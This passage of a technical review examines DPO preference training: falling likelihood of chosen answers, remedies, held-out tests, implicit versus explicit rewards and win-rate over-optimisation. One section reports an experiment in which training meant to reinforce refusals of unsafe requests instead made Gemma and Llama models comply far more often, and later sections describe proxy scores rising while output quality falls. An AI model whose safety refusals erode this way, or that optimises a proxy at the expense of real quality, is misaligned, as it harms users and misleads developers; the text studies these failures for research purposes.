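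They tested the score on OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. For each model and dataset, they ranked the pairs by score, took five groups of 512, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score, and trained the model on each group separately with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, in every model and without exception. In the groups with low scores, the chosen answers became more likely.

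Two other measures of similarity didn't predict the falls. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which Pal and colleagues had earlier linked to displacement. The other compared only the final hidden vectors of the two answers.

However, the CHES score depends strongly on length. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, a pair with a 100-token chosen answer and a 200-token rejected answer would score 10,000, and with the lengths reversed it would score −20,000. Real hidden vectors aren't identical, but over 99% of their dot products were positive for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, and in pairs with high scores the rejected answer was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues didn't compare the score with the difference in length, so it's unclear how much the hidden vectors add beyond length. To filter data, they use a version that averages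 the vectors instead of summing them, which would be zero in both examples.

### When training to refuse made models comply

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement can change behaviour that matters, in this case the refusal of unsafe requests. They took the 450 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and removed 15 that lacked human-labelled answers. They then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts. Both models already refused most of the requests before this training.

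For each prompt, the model generated two answers, and a judge model classified each one as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers were the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The researchers ran one epoch of DPO with $\beta=0.1$, then sampled new answers and classified them with the same judge.

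The DPO loss and the refusal rates both fell. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar.

Refusal rates dropped as much when the researchers trained only on pairs with two refusals, so the training pairs with two non-refusals can't explain the drop. How the reward model ranked refusals can't explain it either, because choosing the winner at random had a similar effect. The remaining explanation is the mechanism from the "No" and "Never" runs, where making one refusal less likely also makes similar refusals less likely, and the probability moves to answers that comply.

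The size of the drop probably depends on the training settings. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one that still lowered the loss over the epoch, so a lower rate might have caused a smaller drop. The experiment also used a small dataset with an unusually high share of near-equivalent pairs. The result still matters for a run with a loss of 3e-5 because displacement reversed the intended behaviour within a single epoch, while the loss was falling.

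### When is a fall in the chosen probability harmless?

In a 200-token answer, a 10-nat fall in log-probability lowers each token's probability by only about 5% on average. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Because DPO has often improved general instruction-following, they think displacement was probably benign in many of those runs.

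Some fall is also to be expected when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers. If those answers resemble samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. The reference already gives its own typical answers as much probability as it can on average, so any change takes some away. The formula is exact only for fresh samples, and training can raise the particular answers in its dataset.

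Prior fine-tuning isn't necessary for displacement, though. In the one-token experiments, Llama's probability for "Sure" over "Yes" fell from 0.99 to almost zero without it, a larger fall than with it. For OLMo and "No" over "Never", the fall was smaller without fine-tuning, at 0.13 compared with 0.84.

Another harmless cause is that the same answer appears in several pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's likelihood if its true chance of winning is higher than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the true chance is lower. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons should therefore become less likely if the policy's implicit rewards give it an 80% chance of winning.

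These replies don't apply to tasks with few acceptable answers. On a maths problem, most possible answers are wrong, so probability that leaves a correct solution will usually go to an incorrect one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to make models worse at maths and reasoning. Both that paper and Razin and colleagues connect this to displacement.

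The logged log-probabilities of the chosen answers don't show whether displacement is benign or catastrophic, because they don't include the answers that gained probability. A useful check is to take the pairs with the most negative chosen rewards, sample several answers to their prompts from both the reference and the policy, and compare them. In the refusal experiment, a few dozen samples would have revealed the problem.

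### Remedies and their costs

**Adding a likelihood term.** The simplest remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. For a small step on one pair, the change in the chosen log-probability is then proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(\|g_+\|^2-g_+\!\cdot g_-\big)+\lambda\|g_+\|^2$$

The new term always pushes the model to make the chosen answer more likely. Its weight, $\lambda$, stays fixed, while the weight on the DPO gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. At $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 10.4, the DPO weight is only 3e-6, so even $\lambda=0.01$ is over 3,000 times larger. Late in training, the model therefore mostly learns to imitate the chosen answers, including their mistakes. $\lambda$ must also be tuned.

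In the refusal experiment, adding this term with $\lambda$ = 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports little decline in the likelihood of chosen answers when training with such a term, but didn't test whether it would have declined without the term. Users can add the term in Hugging Face's TRL by listing "sft" as an extra loss type with its own weight. The combined loss then includes this term, so the conversions from loss to margin apply only to the DPO part, and a combined loss of 3e-5 would require near-certain chosen answers.

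**The DPO-Positive penalty.** Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive, from 2024, acts only on chosen answers that have fallen below their reference probability. It subtracts a penalty from the log-ratio gap:

$$m'=\beta\left[h-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$h$ is the log-ratio gap, and $m'$ replaces the reward margin in the DPO loss. With $\lambda=5$, the worked pair's 10-nat fall would subtract 50 nats from its 104-nat gap, and its loss would be 0.0045 instead of 3e-5. While the penalty is active, the chosen answer's probability falls only if $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)\|g_+\|^2$. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 3, any $\lambda$ above 0.5 would make that probability rise.

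The DPO-Positive penalty is inside the sigmoid, so it weakens along with the rest of the gradient once the margin is wide. The policy can also offset the penalty by making the rejected answer even less likely. Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by another 50 nats would bring the worked pair's loss back to 3e-5, with the chosen answer still below its starting point. A low DPO-Positive loss therefore makes a large fall in the chosen answer's probability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

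In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues also tried filtering out pairs with similar answers. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. Scoring the pairs takes one pass through the dataset with the starting model, but the filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, while keeping more led to lower refusal rates.

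Filtering also shortened the training. Five percent of about 370 pairs is 18, which fits into one batch of 32, so an epoch would be a single update instead of about 12. Fewer updates could explain why refusal rates didn't drop, but not why they rose. The researchers also trained on human-labelled pairs, each with one clear refusal and one clear non-refusal. The chosen answers then became more likely and the refusal rates didn't fall, though this run used a learning rate five times lower. They didn't test whether filtering helps with general instruction-following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes keeping the pairs that the model can barely tell apart and handling them separately with a method called ComPO.

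Pipano and colleagues trace the drop in the chosen answers' probability to the derivation of the DPO loss. The KL penalty in RLHF covers every possible answer, but they prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to the same loss. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives each answer in the dataset, including the chosen one, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This result concerns ideal solutions and doesn't predict what an optimiser will find.

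Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest when an answer keeps its reference probability. In the loss, each log-ratio $u$ becomes $u\,e^{-u}$, which grows very quickly in magnitude as an answer loses probability. At $\beta=0.01$, if the chosen answer's probability stayed the same, the rejected answer's log-probability would have to fall by only 5.3 nats to reach a loss of 3e-5, compared with 1,041 nats under DPO.

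They compared the two losses in the four-epoch summarisation run. A GPT-4 judge compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Of the chosen answers whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% became less likely in every later epoch, compared with 99.63% under DPO. SquaredPO's win rate after four epochs was 51.0%, which is hardly better than the starting model. SquaredPO avoided the damage that DPO did in later epochs, but stopping DPO after the first epoch would also have avoided it. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and trained only adapters, so a tuned SquaredPO run might do better.

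*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Keeping the chosen answers' probability from falling may still be worthwhile for refusals or maths, where displacement does the most harm, even if it doesn't raise average scores.

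## What does a test on held-out preferences show?

A held-out test computes the loss and the reward accuracy on labelled pairs whose prompts were not used in training. Memorising training labels doesn't help the model on these pairs, but learning a feature shared by the whole dataset does. The test doesn't require the model to generate text, so it takes little compute, but this also limits what it can detect.

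### Building the test set

Pairs that share a prompt must stay on the same side of the split, as in the memorisation tests. If each prompt has six pairs (every pairing of four answers) and a random 10% of pairs goes into the test set, a test pair has a 99.999% chance of sharing its prompt with at least one training pair.

Rewordings of a prompt are harder to catch than exact copies. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li collected 4,275 prompts from public datasets and first removed 712 that matched exactly after lower-casing and stripping punctuation. They then compared the rest by embedding (a vector that represents a text's meaning) and kept one prompt from each group with a cosine similarity above 0.70, which removed another 192. For a held-out test, the same comparison should be run between the training and test prompts, so that no test prompt closely resembles a training prompt.

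The test labels should come from the same process as the training labels, with the same kind of judges and the same instructions. Otherwise a drop in accuracy may only mean that the new judges have different tastes. Disagreement among labellers also limits the accuracy a model can reach. If 75% of labellers prefer the more popular answer in every pair, even a perfect model scores only 75%, so 72% would be a very good result. Collecting extra labels for a few hundred pairs gives an estimate of that limit.

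Two more test sets are worth building, because a model can do well on data from one source and badly on data from another. One should have prompts from a different source or subject area. The other should have the original kind of prompts, but with answers from models that didn't write any of the training data. Reporting results for each set separately shows which change lowers the model's performance.

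All these scores need to be compared with a rule that always picks the longer answer. If that rule is right for 68% of the test pairs, a policy with 70% accuracy may have learned little beyond a preference for length. The policy could be right on 88% of the pairs where the longer answer won and 32% of the others, so it helps to report accuracy for the two groups separately.

On 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 73%, which is too wide to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs they disagree on affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 2,000 pairs and the first model is right on 180 of those. Its lead is 3 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 4.7. If several pairs share a prompt, their errors tend to occur together, so the calculation should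 resample whole prompts. None of these intervals includes the effect of the random seed, which takes repeated training runs to measure.

### Why held-out loss and accuracy can part

Reward accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size. After a run with a training loss of 3e-5, the margins on new pairs may be about as large as on the training pairs, even where the model is wrong. Suppose that every held-out margin has a size of 10.4 and 30% have the wrong sign. The accuracy is 70%, but the loss is

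$$0.7\times 0.00003+0.3\times 10.4\approx 3.1$$

The untrained model had a loss of 0.693 on the same pairs, so training made the loss much worse. Even so, the trained model ranks the responses in new pairs with reasonable accuracy.

The high loss comes from overconfidence. The model gives every prediction a probability of 0.99997, but only 70% are right. Dividing every margin by 12.3 would leave the accuracy at 70% and reduce the loss to 0.611. For a DPO model trained with $\beta=0.1$, this is the same as computing the rewards with $\beta=0.008$. This rescaling corrects the probabilities but doesn't change the policy's weights, so the model would write the same text.

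Held-out loss can even rise during a run while accuracy improves. Suppose the margins at an early checkpoint all have size 1 and 32% of them have the wrong sign. Accuracy is then 68% and held-out loss is 0.63. If the margins at a later checkpoint have size 10.4 and 30% have the wrong sign, accuracy rises to 70%, but the loss is five times as high. Anyone who reports that a run overfitted should therefore say which measure they used.

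Accuracy often changes little with extra training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, report validation accuracies between 78.1% and 80.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model after DPO on UltraFeedback with 12 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and number of epochs. At $\beta=0.1$ and the higher of two learning rates, accuracy was 80.0% after one epoch and 78.7% after three.

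A low held-out loss, by contrast, guarantees high accuracy. By the same bound as for the training loss, if the average held-out loss is 0.013, at most 1.9% of pairs can have a reward margin with the wrong sign.

### Implicit and explicit reward models on new data

DPO's implicit reward is naturally compared with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They used three training sets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, and Arena, a set of people's votes on chatbot conversations. They repeated each run with three random seeds, then tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over the seeds.

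| Model | Training set | Same dataset: implicit / explicit | Other datasets: implicit / explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6% / 75.3% | 59.2% / 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% / 70.8% | 59.7% / 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% / 77.5% | 62.0% / 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2% / 79.1% | 64.3% / 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% / 71.7% | 66.3% / 68.3% |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% / 82.5% | 67.7% / 69.0% |
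| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1% / 78.8% | 62.6% / 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% / 72.3% | 63.2% / 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% / 81.6% | 66.4% / 69.2% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, implicit and explicit reward models have nearly the same average accuracy, at 76.7% and 76.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two fit the training data about equally well. On the other datasets, the explicit model is more accurate in every comparison. Lin and colleagues report that implicit models do 3% worse on average under distribution shift, and 7% worse at most.

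That deficit is small compared with the drop in accuracy on new data, which in the table is about 13 points for implicit models and 10 for explicit ones. For both kinds of model, a held-out score from the training dataset would have been a poor predictor of accuracy on new data.

Some of the differences are also smaller than the variation between seeds. For Gemma 7B trained on Arena, the explicit model leads by 1.0 point on other datasets, but its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.1 points between seeds. In the Gemma 2B results for individual test sets, the implicit model does slightly better in 4 of 15 cases, including when it is trained on Arena and tested on Nectar, another chat dataset.

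Switching to another dataset changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma 2B. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, both labelled by the same group of people. For new answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 label them by UltraFeedback's own procedure. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

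### Same meaning, different words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this gap arises because implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in an answer.

An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden vector $h$ that the network produces after reading the whole answer. If only the scoring layer trains, one small step on a pair changes the reward of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

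$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,\sigma(-m)\;h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The tokens matter only through the hidden vectors. Since texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, a lesson about one wording carries over to others.

The implicit reward works differently, as one-token answers show. The log-probability gap between two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

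$$\log\pi(a\mid x)-\log\pi(b\mid x)=(W_a-W_b)\cdot h_x$$

with one vector $W$ per token in the last layer. If the hidden vectors stay fixed, a DPO step on "Yes" over "No" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The gap between "Sure" and "Never" stays where it was, so the reward margin on that new pair is zero however long training goes on. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens remains at 50% in this setting, counting ties as half right. The explicit model can rank the same tokens correctly if its hidden vectors separate the two kinds of answer.

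With longer answers, the implicit reward of a new answer tends to rise where it shares tokens with a chosen training answer. It can fall where the new answer uses a different word in a similar place, because raising the probability of one word leaves less for the other. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of a good answer.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and always marked the agreeing answers as chosen. They trained all layers of four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. On new prompts with the original eight answers, as in a conventional held-out test, both kinds of reward model had an accuracy of 100%. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy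 fell to 1.9%.

Eight handwritten answers are an unusually narrow dataset. The paper's larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with three seeds. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 created the reworded set by paraphrasing test answers or translating them into French or Spanish.

| Training set | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
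| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row shows most clearly why relying on one test set is risky. Both kinds of model scored 97% on new maths pairs from their own dataset, but the implicit models were barely better than chance on maths pairs from another benchmark. In the third row, by contrast, implicit rewards were ahead by 10 points on maths and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The claim that "implicit rewards generalise worse" is therefore too broad unless it specifies the kind of shift between training and test data.

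On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback itself, Lin and colleagues found a gap of between zero and 2.7 points, while Razin and colleagues later found one of more than 10. Razin and colleagues attribute their gap to new wording in the test answers, but the test answers in the earlier experiments would also have had new wording. Differences in models and training settings may explain some of the discrepancy, since Lin and colleagues chose their DPO settings by validation accuracy on UltraFeedback.

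### How recent DPO models score on RMGAP

*RMGAP*, from 2026, tests whether a reward model adjusts to what a user asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each answer has its own prompts, written to make it the best fit of the four. Tulu 3 8B DPO picked the better-fitting answer in 55.4% of comparisons. The best explicit reward model listed, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 70.0%.

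On this benchmark, a scorer that ignores the prompt averages exactly 50%, because if it always ranks answer A above answer B, it is right for A's prompts and wrong for B's. The same is true of a rule based only on length. The DPO model scores about 5 points higher.

The DPO and Skywork models trained on different data and started from different base models, so the 15-point gap between them doesn't isolate the difference between implicit and explicit rewards. The explicit Tulu 3 8B reward model is a closer comparison because it has the same base model as the DPO version. It scored 62.7%, a gap of 7 points. Language models wrote all the test's answers and tailored prompts. The test also covers only differences in style, so a low score doesn't rule out good judgement about whether an answer is correct.

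### High held-out accuracy and unusable output

A model can do well on held-out preferences and still fail to generate coherent text. In January 2024, Bram Vanroy (BramVanroy, 2024) asked Hugging Face users for help with a Dutch chat model based on Mistral. He had run DPO for one epoch on pairs in which the chosen answer always came from a GPT-4 model and the rejected answer from a weaker model. The training loss was 0.021, the validation loss 0.013 and the reward accuracy 99.5%. In use, the model often broke down after one or two tokens and then repeated a string of slashes and asterisks.

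The model went through the data once, and its validation loss was lower than its training loss, which is inconsistent with simple overfitting. It could get a low loss on both sets by learning almost any feature that distinguishes GPT-4's Dutch from the weaker model's.

Vanroy used $\beta=0.01$, so even these modest losses correspond to very large changes in the model. A loss of 0.021 implies an average log-ratio gap of at least 385 nats, and 0.013 implies at least 434. The validation loss is over 400 times higher than 3e-5, yet the gap it implies is about four times the 104 nats that a loss of 3e-5 requires at $\beta=0.1$.

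The test couldn't detect the repeated symbols because it scores only the two answers in each pair. Suppose the policy gives a slash a 90% probability as the third token of every answer, and the remaining tokens share the other 10% in their old proportions. The chosen and rejected answers each lose 2.3 nats of log-probability, which cancels in the margin, so loss and accuracy stay the same. But nine out of ten sampled answers will have a misplaced slash as their third token.

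Nobody in the thread established the cause. One user suspected that the first few tokens were enough to tell the two answers apart, and suggested making rejected answers by having the weaker model continue the opening of a GPT-4 answer. Another guessed that stray formatting in the chosen answers had been included in the loss. A third had seen similar breakdowns with Mistral 7B, but at a $\beta$ above 0.5 or after too many epochs. Vanroy lowered the learning rate from 5e-7 to 1e-7, dropped one of his two datasets and shortened the maximum length, but the symbols still appeared for some prompts.

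Vanroy's follow-up post six days later describes a search over four values of $\beta$, two learning rates and four batch sizes. By then he thought that the pairs were easy and that a very small $\beta$ let the model move too far from its starting point. He released a version with $\beta=0.1$, and its model card, *GEITje 7B ultra*, includes the validation log:

| | Run with broken output | Released model |
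|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Validation loss | 0.013 | 0.0139 |
| Reward accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Average log-ratio gap | at least 434 nats | 117 nats |

The held-out scores are nearly the same, although one model was unusable and Vanroy recommended the other. Only the gap differs clearly, and the real difference is probably larger than the table shows. The released model's loss implies a gap of at least 43 nats, but the measured gap was nearly three times that because a few difficult pairs accounted for much of the loss. Even in the released model, the chosen answers had become 21 nats less likely on average, and the rejected ones 139 nats less likely.

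The data and the maximum length changed along with $\beta$, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The failed attempt at a fix is closer to the released model, with the same remaining dataset and maximum length. If Vanroy kept $\beta$ at 0.01 for that attempt, the main known differences are $\beta$ and the learning rate, and the broken model had the lower learning rate, which makes $\beta$ the most likely explanation. In his paper on the model, *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024), Vanroy also blames the low $\beta$ for "repetitions and hallucinations". His *Fietje* (2024), on another Dutch model trained on about 18,700 pairs, again reports difficulty finding a $\beta$ that avoided hallucinations and forgetting, and settles on 0.2. This is still one practitioner's experience with one family of datasets, and he didn't publish a run that changed only $\beta$.

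Vanroy later made the preference data harder. For a new version of the dataset, GPT-4 rated both answers for their Dutch, helpfulness and conciseness, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. A smaller subset kept only pairs in which both answers averaged at least 4 out of 5 and the averages differed by 0.25 to 2 points. A test on such pairs would better show whether a model had learned more than how to tell which system wrote an answer. It would still not detect the repeated symbols, because it too scores only existing text.

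Razin and colleagues found the same gap between ranking answers and writing them in a controlled experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on preference pairs about graphs. Each chosen answer listed a Hamiltonian cycle (a route that visits every point once and returns to the start), and each rejected answer listed the points in an order that doesn't form one. On held-out graphs, the implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. When they asked the DPO model to write routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the graphs in its training set.

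## Does a better fit to preferences produce better answers?

To find out whether training has improved a model's answers, developers sample new answers from it and have a judge compare them with answers from a fixed comparison model. The judge can be a person or another language model. The win rate is the probability that the judge prefers the trained model's answer:

$$\text{win rate}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big]$$

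Here $\pi_0$ is the comparison model. A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison model. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO had a win rate of 24.6% on AlpacaEval 2. This was higher than before training, but below 50% because the benchmark uses answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, for comparison.

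Some papers use "win rate" for a quantity that involves no sampling. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) calculates it from log-probabilities, with the base model as the baseline. DPO scored 43.4% on this measure, and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, scored 87.6%. SimPO's lead did not carry over to how well the models' written answers followed instructions. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, DPO scored 54.9% and SimPO 54.0%, a difference of about one standard deviation between training runs.

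### The argument that only win rate counts

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a language model that meets their two conditions for being grounded in preference data alone.

**Preference consistency.** If there is only one prompt, and the model and the comparison model each always give one fixed answer to it, the model's score must be an increasing function, $h$, of the probability that judges prefer its answer to the comparison model's.

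**Prevalence consistency** requires the score to be a weighted average. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of comparison answers.

The proof starts from the fact that any model is a mixture of models that always give one answer. Its score is therefore a weighted average over single answers by the second condition, and each term in that average is $h(p)$ by the first. The result is the win-rate formula above with $h(p)$ in place of $p$. Choosing $h(p)=p$ gives the ordinary win rate.

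Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second condition because they score answers from a dataset, and the model may almost never write those answers. In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues' model picked the correct route in 99.3% of pairs but never wrote a correct route.

Since the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, it is only as convincing as the two conditions. Requiring a weighted average excludes some reasonable evaluations. A model that wins 60% of comparisons on every prompt has the same win rate as one that always wins on 60% of prompts and always loses on the rest. A developer who worries about the prompts where a model does worst would want to tell these models apart, but a score for those prompts isn't a weighted average. Measures of variety in a model's answers are also excluded for this reason.

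The definition also doesn't specify $h$, and different choices can rank two models differently. Suppose model A wins 60% of the time on every prompt, while model B wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 15% on the other half. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. With $h(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the choice that corresponds to RLHF, B scores higher, 1.43 to 0.41.

Preference data record which answers judges prefer. If judges prefer confident mistakes to hesitant correct answers, a model can raise its win rate by making confident mistakes. Zhang and Ranganath limit their formal claim to preference data alone, so the claim doesn't rule out tests of correctness or safety that use other information.

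To judge DPO's loss and accuracy, we need only the part of the definition that weights answers in proportion to how often the model writes them. Anyone who cares about a model's output would find this weighting hard to reject, and it applies equally to a test of the worst prompts.

### How a lower loss can come with a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why lowering the DPO loss need not raise the win rate. One is that the loss is computed only on a fixed set of answers. A policy can improve its margins on those answers while moving probability to worse ones outside the dataset, as Vanroy's Dutch model did when it produced slashes and asterisks. Sampling the pairs from the starting model doesn't solve this, because the policy's own answers change during training.

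The other reason applies even if every pair contains a fresh answer from the current policy and the labels reflect the true preference probabilities. Each comparison contributes $p$, the probability that judges prefer the policy's answer, to the win rate. Its contribution to the DPO loss also depends on the margin, and therefore on how much the policy has changed each answer's probability.

Their example has one prompt and three possible answers. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer A to C 93% of the time.

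| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Policy 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Policy 2 | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% |

Zhang and Ranganath report losses of 0.51 for policy 1 and 0.78 for policy 2, and win rates over the starting model of 0.54 and 0.67, so the policy with the lower loss has the lower win rate. However, these figures don't match the probabilities in the table. At $\beta=1$, those probabilities give losses of 0.69 and 0.86 and win rates of 0.51 and 0.78, so the paper seems to have printed the win rates as losses. Policy 1 still has both the lower loss and the lower win rate in the recalculated figures.

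Policy 2 has the higher win rate because it usually writes A, the best answer. Its loss is high because it has made B 5.5 nats less likely relative to C, even though judges slightly prefer B. Comparisons between its own C and the starting model's B occur only 10% of the time, but they contribute 0.33 of the total loss of 0.86. They hardly affect the win rate, because B and C are almost equally good.

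A loss of 0.86 is worse than the starting value of 0.693, so a normal run would be unlikely to end at policy 2. In another of their examples, with the same starting model and preferences, both policies have losses below 0.693. A policy with probabilities of 60%, 7% and 33% has a loss of 0.59 and a win rate of 0.69. One with 56%, 43% and 1% has a higher loss, 0.64, but a slightly higher win rate, 0.70, and a slightly smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

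These constructed cases prove that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, but they don't show how often a lower loss fails to raise the win rate in practice. They also don't apply to a run with a loss of 3e-5, because true preference probabilities like these keep the loss far above that value. At such a low loss, the main concern is the fixed set of answers.

### Ranking accuracy rises while win rate falls

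Chen and colleagues observed such a disagreement in 2024 while training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. At checkpoints during one epoch, they measured the win rate on 500 sampled responses, using AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. They also recorded ranking accuracy and how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

While the weights were close to the reference model's, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved farther away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so this was over-optimisation without overfitting, and a developer who watched only that loss would have continued training.

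In a second experiment, they gave the reference term its own coefficient, $\gamma$, much as Cho suggests in his blog post:

$$m_\gamma=\beta\,(\delta_\theta-\gamma\,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

As before, $\delta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\gamma=1$ is ordinary DPO. Across models trained with nine values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 2, win rate and ranking accuracy moved together more closely at larger $\gamma$, where the reference model has more influence.

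Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far from the reference damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, but they didn't test this directly. They also took their prompts from the training set, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the model's answers on new prompts.

### Over-optimisation within the first epoch

The largest study of this decline is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that uses the hinge loss. They tested seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model and loss, for a total of 63 runs.

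For each checkpoint, they sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts. They calculated the win rate by having GPT-4 Turbo compare each summary with the one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order. They also measured the KL divergence from the reference model on the same posts.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. In runs where a small $\beta$ let the model move far from the reference, the win rate peaked after about 25% of the epoch. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 updates, shortly after the 150-update learning-rate warm-up ends. The model sees each pair only once in an epoch, so the later decline can't come from repeated passes over the same data. The exact peak is uncertain because each run had only four checkpoints before its end.

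The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for over-optimisation in RLHF. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data don't single out this formula. The constants also have to come from measured win rates, so the formula can't locate the peak from the training log alone.

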